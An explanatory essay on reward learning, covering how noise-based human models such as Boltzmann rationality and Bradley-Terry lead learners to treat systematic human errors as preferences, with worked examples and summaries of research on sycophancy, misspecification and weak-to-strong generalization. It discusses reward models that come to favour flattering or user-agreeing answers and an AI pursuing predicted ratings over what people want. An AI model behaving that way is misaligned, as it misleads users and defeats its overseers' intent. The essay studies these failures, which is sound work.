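# Why wrong assumptions about human error matter more as reward learners become more capable

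## How a reward learner interprets human behaviour, and the argument in outline

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers people's preferences from their behaviour, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer has written down. The system uses people's actions, choices or ratings to infer a numerical score for outcomes, then acts to make that score as high as it can. The best-known use of reward learning is in training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly.

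A reward learner infers what people want from their behaviour. People make mistakes, so it needs an assumption about how mistakes arise, and the usual one is that they are random. Psychologists have documented many mistakes that are not random, and a learner that treats them as random can conclude that people want the results of their mistakes. One argument in AI safety is that this misinterpretation does more harm as reward learners become more capable.

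### Rewards, policies and working backwards

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat set to 70°F. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and finds a good policy by trial and error.

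For most things people care about, nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should stay polite. For either one, it is very hard to find a formula that a machine could not maximise in some unintended way. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three procedures for doing this, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Even under that assumption, many reward functions fit the same policy. Someone who watches the heater come on below 70 cannot tell whether the reward for success is 1 or 10. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every policy equally good.

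Ng and Russell's reason for learning the reward instead of copying the behaviour, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is that the reward is the most compact and transferable description of a task. A system that copies a driver's habits will copy the wrong turns too, and has little guidance in a city the driver never visited. If it learns what the driver cares about, it can plan a better route than the driver would. Doing better than the person is much of the appeal of reward learning, and it depends on telling the wrong turns apart from the preferences.

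### The probability of a choice

A learned reward is the reward function that the learner infers from a person's behaviour, as distinct from what the person actually values. There are two common ways to infer it. One is Bayes' rule, which Ramachandran and Amir applied to the problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by how likely the observed behaviour would be if that candidate were true, and rescales the results so they sum to one. The other way is maximum likelihood, in which the learner drops the starting probabilities and keeps only the candidate that makes the observed behaviour most likely. The full Bayesian calculation is often intractable, so systems built on neural networks generally use maximum likelihood.

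Either way the learner needs to know how likely a given action is for a person with given values. That is its human model, and the designer has to supply it. The standard choice is Boltzmann rationality, named after the physicist whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same shape. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out, a person facing a set of options picks option c with probability

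P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the option's reward, exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all the options. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows without limit the person never errs.

Suppose a driver can take the motorway or the coast road, and values the motorway one unit more. With two options, the formula for the probability of taking the motorway reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward. The driver takes the motorway 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

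The learner uses the same calculation in reverse to infer the driver's preference from the driver's choices. A learner with β = 1 starts with even odds on "motorway better by one" and "coast road better by one". A single motorway trip has probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so it raises the learner's confidence that the driver prefers the motorway from 50% to 73%. Each further motorway trip multiplies the odds by e. After three such trips the learner is 95% confident, and after ten the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A maximum-likelihood learner that sees 73 motorway trips in 100 would estimate the reward gap directly as ln(73/27), or about 1.

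The data can reveal only the product of β and the gap, since a gap of 2 with β = ½ predicts exactly the same trips as a gap of 1 with β = 1. The designer must therefore fix β or estimate it some other way. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, report that earlier work often left β at 1 or a rule-of-thumb value, though their own experiments favoured fitting it to the person. For any β above zero, the formula never makes the worse of two options the more likely choice.

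### The same assumption inside language models

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons use reward models based on the same formula, known in this setting as the Bradley-Terry model. This model, from 1952, gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as exp(r), this probability becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), which is the driver's formula with β = 1. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' Elo points to predict who wins.

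Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to modern neural networks. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They fitted a reward to the answers while a second network learned to maximise it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They also added to the human model a 10% chance that the person answers completely at random, because people still make some errors even when one clip is clearly better. This change allows for more errors but still treats them as random rather than systematic.

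For language models the fitting works on text. Given a prompt and two answers, the network outputs a score for each, and training minimises −log of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's actual choice. If the preferred answer already scores one unit higher, the penalty is 0.31; if it scores one unit lower, 1.31. Repeated over many comparisons, this pushes the scores towards whatever ordering best predicts the raters. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind. Developers now combine it with other methods, including training on tasks with checkable answers, and AI systems supply some of the comparisons. (Lambert's book also uses β for the strength of a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, which is an unrelated quantity.)

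### Why the noise model became the default

The earlier model, perfect rationality, assumes that the person never errs. A learner using it treats every choice as a hard constraint on the reward, so a single mistake permanently rules out the true reward. Under the Boltzmann model, a mistake only makes the true reward somewhat less probable, and later choices can raise its probability again. Ghosal and colleagues recount that several research groups arrived at the Boltzmann model in the late 2000s for different reasons.

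Treating people as noisy optimisers also worked in practice. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and fitted a reward over 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On a road network like this one the fitting problem is convex, so a learner that keeps improving its fit cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. On trips not used for training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road. Taxi drivers in their own city are probably about as close to noisy optimisers as people get, and the task has few features and a known map. Jeon and colleagues later showed that one formula could cover demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections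 and a person switching a robot off, which made it even more convenient.

They also justified the Boltzmann formula as the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions when all you know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best on average. That makes it a reasonable model when you know nothing more about the person's errors, but less reasonable once you know which way the errors tend to go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann person would, oddly, have to estimate the value of every option perfectly and then err only in choosing. People with limited time and attention often go wrong earlier, when they estimate the values.

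### Errors with and without a direction

A rater makes a random error when they mean to click the left-hand answer but click the right-hand one, or the reverse. With enough ratings, such errors shrink the estimated gap between two answers but don't change which ranks higher.

A systematic error goes in the same direction each time a given kind of situation occurs. Someone who shops for groceries while hungry, for example, buys too much each time. The standard laboratory case is the Linda problem, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce the trouble with comparison data. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more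 probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three raters in four make that choice, a learner with β = 1 will score the wrong answer higher by ln 3, about 1.1 units. Using ten times as many raters would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Misspecification means that the learner's list of possibilities omits the true relation between the person's values and behaviour. Suppose a landlord finds a tenant's flat at 15°C all winter and concludes that the tenant likes the cold, when in fact the tenant cannot work the thermostat. If the landlord never considers that explanation, a second winter of readings will only make the landlord more certain. A learner whose human model included the effect of hunger on shopping could draw the right conclusion from the same overfull trolley, so systematic errors mislead only learners whose models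 leave them out.

Skalse and Abate think the standard human models are misspecified in most real situations and that, outside very narrow domains, nobody will ever build an entirely correct one. How much this matters depends on the model and on which assumption is wrong. They proved that the Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate misspecification, whereas the assumption of perfect rationality is highly sensitive to it. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about how steeply a person discounts the future, and a good deal of human error involves such discounting.

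### What "more capable" covers

The claim that the harm grows with capability is vague on its own, because a reward learner can become more capable in three ways. First, it can get better at learning, with more data and a richer reward model that captures finer distinctions in what people choose. Second, it can get better at optimising, which means finding the actions that score highest on the learned reward. The simplest example is best-of-N, in which a system drafts N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means a more extensive search. Third, it can gain reach by acting in more kinds of situation and taking actions with larger consequences, as when software that used to recommend films begins to manage a household's savings.

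These strands can vary independently. A recommendation system may have enormous reach but search quite weakly, and a laboratory model may search hard in a toy world with nothing at stake. Better learning might even reduce the harm that stronger optimisation adds, so evidence about one strand is not enough to draw conclusions about the others.

### The argument

1. People err systematically. In some recurring situations their choices depart from their own values in a consistent direction.
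2. A learner that assumes random noise reads such errors as values, because the only way it can explain a consistent lean is a reward that favours what people lean towards.
3. A more capable learner does not shed this misreading by itself. More data and larger models improve its predictions of what people choose, and the errors are part of what people choose.
4. A more capable learner optimises the misread reward harder, and over more consequential actions, so the person loses more by the person's own lights.
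5. The available remedies do not reliably keep pace. These are better models of human error, deference (letting a person's decision stand, including a decision to stop the system) and continuing correction of the learned reward.

The conclusion is that the same wrong assumption about human error does more harm in a more capable reward learner. Someone can accept this and still think that capable systems will do far more good than weak ones overall, or that their designers will change the assumption in time.

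Calling a choice an error assumes that the person has values apart from the choice, and Horter and colleagues state that their method relies on this assumption. Lambert notes that some economists doubt that preferences are anything more than a way of summarising behaviour. On that view, the Linda raters may still have got the probability wrong, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the hungry shopper to have bought too much.

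The argument depends on the premises about learning and optimising together. If larger learners became better at separating error from value, the misreading might shrink faster than the growing search could exploit it, and the total harm could fall. A theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward function from the planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, but it leaves open how much modest extra assumptions could achieve. A reader who accepts every step before the remedies can still reject the practical worry if a person with a working off switch, or a steady supply of fresh feedback, would catch the damage while it was small.

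## Why systematic errors are mistaken for values

A reward learner picks the reward function that best predicts people's choices, given its model of how people choose. If that model treats all human error as random noise, the reward function has to account for people's systematic errors as well as their values.

### The reward a learner settles on

"Best predicts" has an exact meaning here. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts events that really follow another. If people make choice c with frequency P(c), and a candidate reward predicts frequency Q(c), the divergence is

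KL(P, Q) = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c))

where the sum runs over the possible choices. It is zero when the predictions match the frequencies exactly and positive otherwise. It also measures how fast evidence builds up against Q: at a divergence of 0.46, a typical observation multiplies the odds against Q, relative to a perfect predictor, by e^0.46, or about 1.6.

Developers who train reward models on comparisons usually minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers preference training as well as image-generating models, points out that this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the rates at which people pick each option and the rates the model predicts.

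*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that Bayesian learners also behave this way. When the true distribution lies outside everything the learner considers, the learner's probability still concentrates around the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This happens because a candidate with a slightly smaller divergence gains an exponentially growing advantage over its rivals as observations accumulate, until its probability far exceeds theirs. The theorem requires independent observations, some prior probability near the closest candidate, and a limit on how complex the set of candidates is.

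The theorem doesn't guarantee that the closest candidate is the right one, although sometimes it is. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of fitting a curve through scattered measurements while wrongly assuming that the measurement errors follow a bell curve. The learner still recovers the correct curve because the errors average out to zero. Reward learning goes wrong when people's errors tend in one direction and the model of the human leaves that tendency out.

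The learner's uncertainty estimates are no safeguard against this mistake. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that when a Bayesian learner's model is misspecified, the share of its "95%" ranges that contain the right value can be arbitrarily far from 95%.

### A correct answer and a flattering one

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question, one correct and the other wrong but flattering to the person who asked. By the raters' own values, the correct answer is worth 1 more, the same gap as between the driver's two roads. So if their errors are only random and β = 1, they pick the correct answer 73% of the time, and the learner recovers the difference in value.

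Now suppose flattery adds 2 to an answer's apparent worth. To the raters the flattering answer now looks better by 1, so they pick it 73% of the time. The learner's noise model has no term for flattery, and it infers that the flattering answer is worth 1 more. A chatbot that kept its highest-scoring draft would then keep the flattering one. The KL divergences show why the learner settles there:

| Candidate: extra worth of the correct answer | Predicted share picking the flattering answer | KL divergence from the actual choices |
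| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 (the true value) | 27% | 0.46 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.11 |
| −1 | 73% | 0 |
| −2 | 88% | 0.08 |

The true value is the worst candidate in the table. A learner that starts with even odds between +1 and −1 will typically reach odds of about 10,000 to 1 against the true value after 20 comparisons.

More data makes this problem worse, because the estimate becomes more precise without getting closer to the truth. The standard error of the estimate, which is roughly its typical distance from the value it is converging on, is 1/√(n × 0.73 × 0.27) for n comparisons. That is about 0.23 at 100 comparisons and 0.023 at 10,000. The estimate stays near −1 while the truth is +1, so the truth is about nine standard errors away at 100 comparisons and nearly ninety at 10,000.

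The learner in this example also fits the data perfectly. It predicts new comparisons from the same raters as well as possible, so testing its predictions would not reveal its mistake. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) defines a learner as misspecified when even its best candidate has a KL divergence above zero. By that definition, this learner is not misspecified, but it is still wrong about what the raters value because none of its candidates included the true relation between their values and their choices.

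*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a systematic bias can survive averaging over a large pool of raters, even if only some of them are affected. The paper considers raters who are distressed when they make their judgements, but the example shows the same effect for flattery. If flattery sways 30% of the raters, the correct answer wins 59% of comparisons and the learner estimates its advantage at 0.37 instead of 1. Hiring a hundred times as many raters from the same pool leaves the estimate at 0.37. The unbiased raters dilute the bias, but adding more raters from the same pool doesn't dilute it further. With a bias of this size, the order reverses only once flattery sways more than half the pool. How often real pools come near that point is an empirical question that *Rater State Bias* leaves open, since its parameter values are illustrative.

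Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer both a general theorem and some measurements. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. They consider a reward model with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any scores. Provided that some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, the model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the raters' log-odds, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, favour agreement. (If the formula cannot fit the choices exactly, the model still favours agreement as long as the bias is large enough compared with the misfit.)

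Averaging log-odds can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose raters lean 60 to 40 towards agreement on nine pairs in ten, but 99 to 1 towards correction on the tenth. The average slightly favours correction. Strong preferences on a few pairs can therefore outweigh a mild bias across most of them, which is an advantage of the standard method.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average, as in the flattering-answer example, but on most prompts the reward models scored the corrections higher. The scores can't establish that biased raters were the cause, because a reward model that lacked the relevant knowledge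 might produce some of the same gaps.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it, even if the rater is not susceptible to flattery. They conjecture that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

### Alice puts off her paper

In the flattery example, the noise model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly with the wrong reward. When people act over many days, the model often can't reproduce their behaviour with any reward, and the learner may then explain the behaviour as noise.

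Steinhardt argued in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a wrong model is a bigger problem than it first appears, because machine learning is good at predicting observed quantities but offers much less assurance about unobserved ones. Steinhardt and Owain Evans then applied this point to reward learning, using the example of a procrastinator called Alice.

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1. Finishing brings a later reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The learner knows the reward for doing the work and has to infer R. Waiting only increases the penalty, so a perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never. Alice does it on the last possible day.

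People often put off tasks they care about. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay reduces the weight of a cost or reward far more if the delay starts today than if it starts at some later date. Tedium today might count in full while the same tedium tomorrow counts for half, so each morning the person would rather start tomorrow.

The learner assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise, and it estimated the amount of noise along with R. After six days of waiting, it assigned very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the work to her. Then Alice finished on the last day, and the estimate jumped back to about where it had been before the first day. A person close to optimal would be unlikely to wait eight days and then do the work, whether or not she cared about the paper. The learner therefore attributed the whole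 sequence to high noise, and behaviour that noisy carries almost no information about R.

The learner was at first confident that Alice didn't care about the paper, then became uncertain whether she did. It never concluded that she cared, as most people would after watching her hand it in. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that she didn't care.

Even the partial recovery required observing Alice until the deadline. Steinhardt and Evans note that most available records of behaviour are short snapshots of many people. A record that stopped on the sixth day would leave the confident mistake uncorrected, and an assistant acting on that record might remove the paper from Alice's calendar.

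They also describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on the hundredth. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the person plans could easily score lower, and a method that selects for predictive accuracy would then discard the better account of what the person wants.

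### Biased people in small simulated worlds

Alice shows one bias in one task. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) is an early systematic comparison of many biases. The study used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, which is needed to check the learner's answer.

They started from the Bellman equation, the standard description of optimal planning:

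V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each available action a, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of each situation s′ that might follow, then averages these sums, weighted by their probabilities P. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The planner takes the action with the highest average. Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer solves it by starting with guessed values and applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

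Chan and colleagues introduced biases by changing each part of the equation. Replacing the strict maximum with a softened one produces Boltzmann noise. Inflating the probability of good outcomes makes the person optimistic. Changing how the person perceives rewards can make losses count more than gains, and lowering γ or limiting planning to a few steps makes the person short-sighted. They also replaced the sum of present and future reward with whichever was larger, to imitate people who judge an experience by its most intense moment.

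Chan and colleagues then generated 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner received up to 30 steps of behaviour from each simulated person and updated its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule, so approximation errors could not affect the result. They scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that gave all 64 candidates equal probability would have a log loss of ln 64, about 4.2.

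When the simulated people had systematic biases and the learner assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10, it could score worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In those cases the learner had moved probability away from the truth, even though its inference was exact, because its model of the people was wrong.

In a second environment, a small frozen lake with holes in the ice, a larger reward lies on the far side of a hole and a smaller one lies close by. A person who plans only four steps ahead doesn't plan far enough to reach the larger reward, so they walk to the smaller one. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the person weighed both rewards, so it infers that the nearby one is worth almost as much as the distant one.

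When the learner had the correct model of the bias, Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's behaviour could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational person's. This was true for at least one strength of every bias except the altered perception of gains and losses. In the lake example, a rational person detours to the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. Someone planning five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so a learner that knows about the short horizon can tell the two cases apart.

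They found the same pattern in a driving simulator with four candidate rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 it would get by assigning equal probability to all four. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690.

So the damage in these experiments comes from the mismatch between the bias and the learner's model of the human, and systematic error doesn't destroy the information in human behaviour. This is encouraging, but the learner that did so well had the exact equation that generated the behaviour. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still worked better than the Boltzmann assumption. But they tested this on simulated people with one bias at a time, and real people have several.

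### Whether adjusting β solves the problem

The learner in Chan's experiments used a fixed β of 10, which assumes a fairly reliable person. That value may have been the problem. A designer could measure how often people err and set β to match, so that the learner gives less weight to unreliable choices.

A wrong value of β can be fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes. Because behaviour reveals only the product of β and the rewards, the learner gets the scale of the rewards wrong but their order right. The paper also considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective. Part of the learner's error then shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the rest depends on how far the demonstrator falls short, and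 "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

That result is partly reassuring, since it means the learner ends up roughly as good as the person it learned from. But Villin and colleagues assume that the same nearby reward explains the person's behaviour in every environment. A short-sighted person's behaviour is hard to explain that way, because what they overlook depends on how far away it is.

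A wrong β matters more when there is little data. Ghosal and colleagues proved that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, a driver might value the motorway one unit more but take the coast road by mistake. At β = 1, the true reward gives that trip a probability of 27%, so the trip is only weak evidence against the true reward. At β = 5, the probability is 0.7%. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates however low the learner sets β. The researchers therefore advise guessing low when β is uncertain.

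Lower confidence protected the learner in several of their simulations. They measured regret, which is 0 when acting on the learned reward does as well as acting on the true one and 1 when it does no better than acting at random. For a simulated person who was both short-sighted and swayed by intense moments, regret was 0.37 with β left at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of both biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to distinguish. In a study of seven people, fitting β also helped when participants steered with slippery controls, but it made little difference when they compared pairs of routes, which they did almost perfectly anyway.

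For optimistic people, fitting β brought no improvement. Ghosal and colleagues found two patterns in the failures. When people were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no candidate reward reproduced their behaviour at any β, and all the candidates were about equally far off. When people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour well and the fitted β was stable across tasks. But the learner did worse than one with the correct model, because nearly every candidate reward fitted equally well. A good fit and a stable β therefore don't show that the learned reward is right.

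*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a similar failure for people who can't attend to everything around them. Its standard learner assumed unlimited attention but could adjust the discount rate, an additional reward, β and a rate of purely random choice. Even with the best combination of these, it failed to reproduce several key properties of the behaviour. The learner that misjudged Alice was also estimating her noise level.

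When raters usually choose the flattering answer over a better one, no positive β changes which answer the learner ranks higher. Suppose the learner considers only two values for the flattering answer's advantage, +1 and the true value, −1, and raters choose that answer 73 times in 100. At β = 1, the odds against the true value are about 10^20 to 1. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the learner more cautious, reducing those odds to about 100 to 1, but 1,000 comparisons at the same rate restore the original odds. A maximum-likelihood learner does even worse with the lower β. Because it now assumes a less reliable rater, it can fit the same 73% only by raising its estimate of the advantage from 1 to 10.

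The learner's errors then depend on how the designer measures β. Ghosal and colleagues used calibration tasks, in which the person pursues a reward that the experimenter already knows. Suppose a designer calibrates the raters on questions where neither answer flatters anyone. The raters pick the better answer 73% of the time, the designer sets β to 1, and the learner goes wrong on the flattering questions exactly as before. If one calibration question in ten involves flattery, the fitted β drops to 0.78 and the learner overrates the flattering answer by slightly more, because it treats the same choices as coming from a less reliable person. If every calibration question involves flattery, the best non-negative β is 0, and the learner avoids the bias only by ignoring the raters completely.

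Without calibration, the designer might judge reliability by how consistently the raters choose, but a strong bias also makes raters very consistent. If flattery added 5 to an answer's apparent worth instead of 2, the raters would pick the flattering answer 98% of the time. A designer who took this agreement as a sign of reliability and raised β would put the most trust in the comparisons where the bias was strongest. Letting β vary between comparisons could help, but only if the designer can tell some other way which comparisons involve flattery.

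## Whether larger learners copy human mistakes more or less

A reward model can learn a bias only if it can detect what triggers the bias. The learner in the flattery example could score flattering answers separately, so it reproduced the raters' choices exactly. A small neural network may be unable to tell a flattering answer from any other wrong one, which can keep it from learning the raters' bias.

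Suppose every comparison pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and one wrong answer in five is flattering. As before, raters pick the correct answer 73% of the time against a plain wrong answer and 27% of the time against a flattering one, so correct answers win 64% of comparisons. A small reward model that detects only correctness scores the correct answer 0.57 higher in every pair. This understates the true gap of 1 but ranks every pair correctly. A larger model that also detects flattery scores correct answers 1 higher than plain wrong ones and 1 lower than flattering ones. It predicts the raters' choices better, with an average training penalty of 0.58 instead of 0.65, but it ranks the wrong answer above the correct one in a fifth of pairs.

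Larger models also start with more knowledge. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining) and later train it on ratings. By then the model may distinguish correct answers from wrong ones better than the raters do, which could help it avoid copying their errors. But pretraining also teaches it a lot about how people respond to flattery, which could help it predict those errors.

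### The best predictor of human ratings

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, contains a well-known argument that learners will copy human raters' errors. In item 20, Yudkowsky writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictive explanation of their ratings includes those errors. He calls this a fact "about the environment, not the optimizer", so a better learning algorithm would not avoid the problem.

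A learner gains a lot by adopting a compactly describable error pattern, such as "raters prefer answers that agree with them", because one short rule improves predictions across thousands of comparisons. No short rule predicts which raters will click the wrong button by accident.

Item 20 also claims that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters. That claim depends on what the system does with the learned reward, so someone can reject it and still accept the point about prediction.

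In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asked John Wentworth why a reward model that was slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth replied that "bias" suggests the ratings are roughly right, but in many situations they are very far from what people want. An approximate reward model could be safe if it were approximately right everywhere. As an example of a poor rating, Wentworth described a day at a theme park in which queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memories.

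Wentworth expected a capable AI to form both a concept of human happiness and a model of how ratings are produced. Whenever the two disagree during training, acting on the model of the ratings earns more reward, so training favours it. Tyre doubted that this would displace everything else the AI had learned. An AI has no detailed model of its raters early in training, so it might first learn simpler lessons, such as "don't hurt people", and keep them. Wentworth thought such fixed habits would matter less in a more general intelligence, but Tyre pointed out that GPT-4 was already fairly general and might still be mostly a collection of heuristics.

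Their disagreement is about what an AI ends up pursuing. The question is simpler for a reward model, because its designers train it to predict ratings and use the prediction as the score. A perfect predictor would reproduce every systematic error in those ratings. It remains uncertain how close real training comes to that limit, and whether larger models get closer.

### Why networks can learn from mostly wrong labels

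In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the character Simplicia points to experiments in which neural networks learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. Simplicia asks why biased ratings should be fatal when these experiments suggest only a small loss of performance.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported the digit result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They gave each training image its correct label once, plus up to 100 labels drawn at random from the ten digits. With 100 random labels per image, about 11 labels in every 101 were correct, barely more than the 10.1 expected by chance. A convolutional network trained on this data still classified 91% of test images correctly. Larger networks tended to do better, while a perceptron, the simplest network they tried, fell to 40%. The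 convolutional network needed more data as noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

This works because the random labels are spread evenly. Each wrong digit receives about 10 of the 101 labels and the right digit receives 11, so a network that outputs the most common label gives the right answer. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, when every wrong label is equally likely, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows, provided that the chance of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit, at which the right label stops being the most common, is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a choice between two answers.

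Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favored one wrong digit, using twenty noisy labels per clean one. As they made that digit more common, accuracy barely changed until it was about as common as the right one. This suggests that a network can rank answers correctly when flattery sways only a minority of raters. But they never made a wrong digit more common than the right one. If most raters choose the flattering answer, a network that outputs the most common label will give the flattering answer.

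The label noise also depended only on which digit an image showed, so the right label remained the most common one for every kind of image. Human errors, however, often depend on what is being rated. Raters could be right 95% of the time overall and still be reliably wrong on the remaining 5%, where the wrong answer flatters them. A network large enough to recognise those cases would learn the wrong answer for them, however accurate the ratings were on average.

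Reward models are also more sensitive than classifiers to a bias that doesn't change which answer most raters prefer. If the right answer's share falls from 70% to 60%, a classifier gives the same output, but a reward model's estimate of the reward gap between the two answers falls from 0.85 to 0.41. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a smaller example, in which stress among some raters raises the share choosing one of two evenly matched answers from 50% to 53%. The fitted gap rises from 0 to 0.12, and the same advantage can recur across a class of prompts.

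In that paper's model, the effects of stress average out, like the random labels in the digit experiments, only if they are independent across raters and centre on a stable preference. But raters who share a vendor and working conditions may make the same errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody had directly measured this correlation. Such correlation makes the estimate less precise but does not add to its bias.

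### Large models trained by small ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a teacher whose errors were not random. To study what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small language model in place of the person. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

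They measured how much of the gap between the teacher and this comparison model the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

Students almost always did better than their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language datasets, covering areas such as ethics and common sense, larger students recovered more of the gap, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

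The last result provides little evidence about whether a student can avoid copying human bias. The "correct" labels in that task were the human raters' own choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have become better at predicting those choices, including any biased ones. The experiment tested whether students could avoid copying a small model's errors in predicting the raters' choices.

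Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, a clear sign of copying. When there are only two possible answers, a perfect student would agree with the teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right, so the excess must come from shared errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels.

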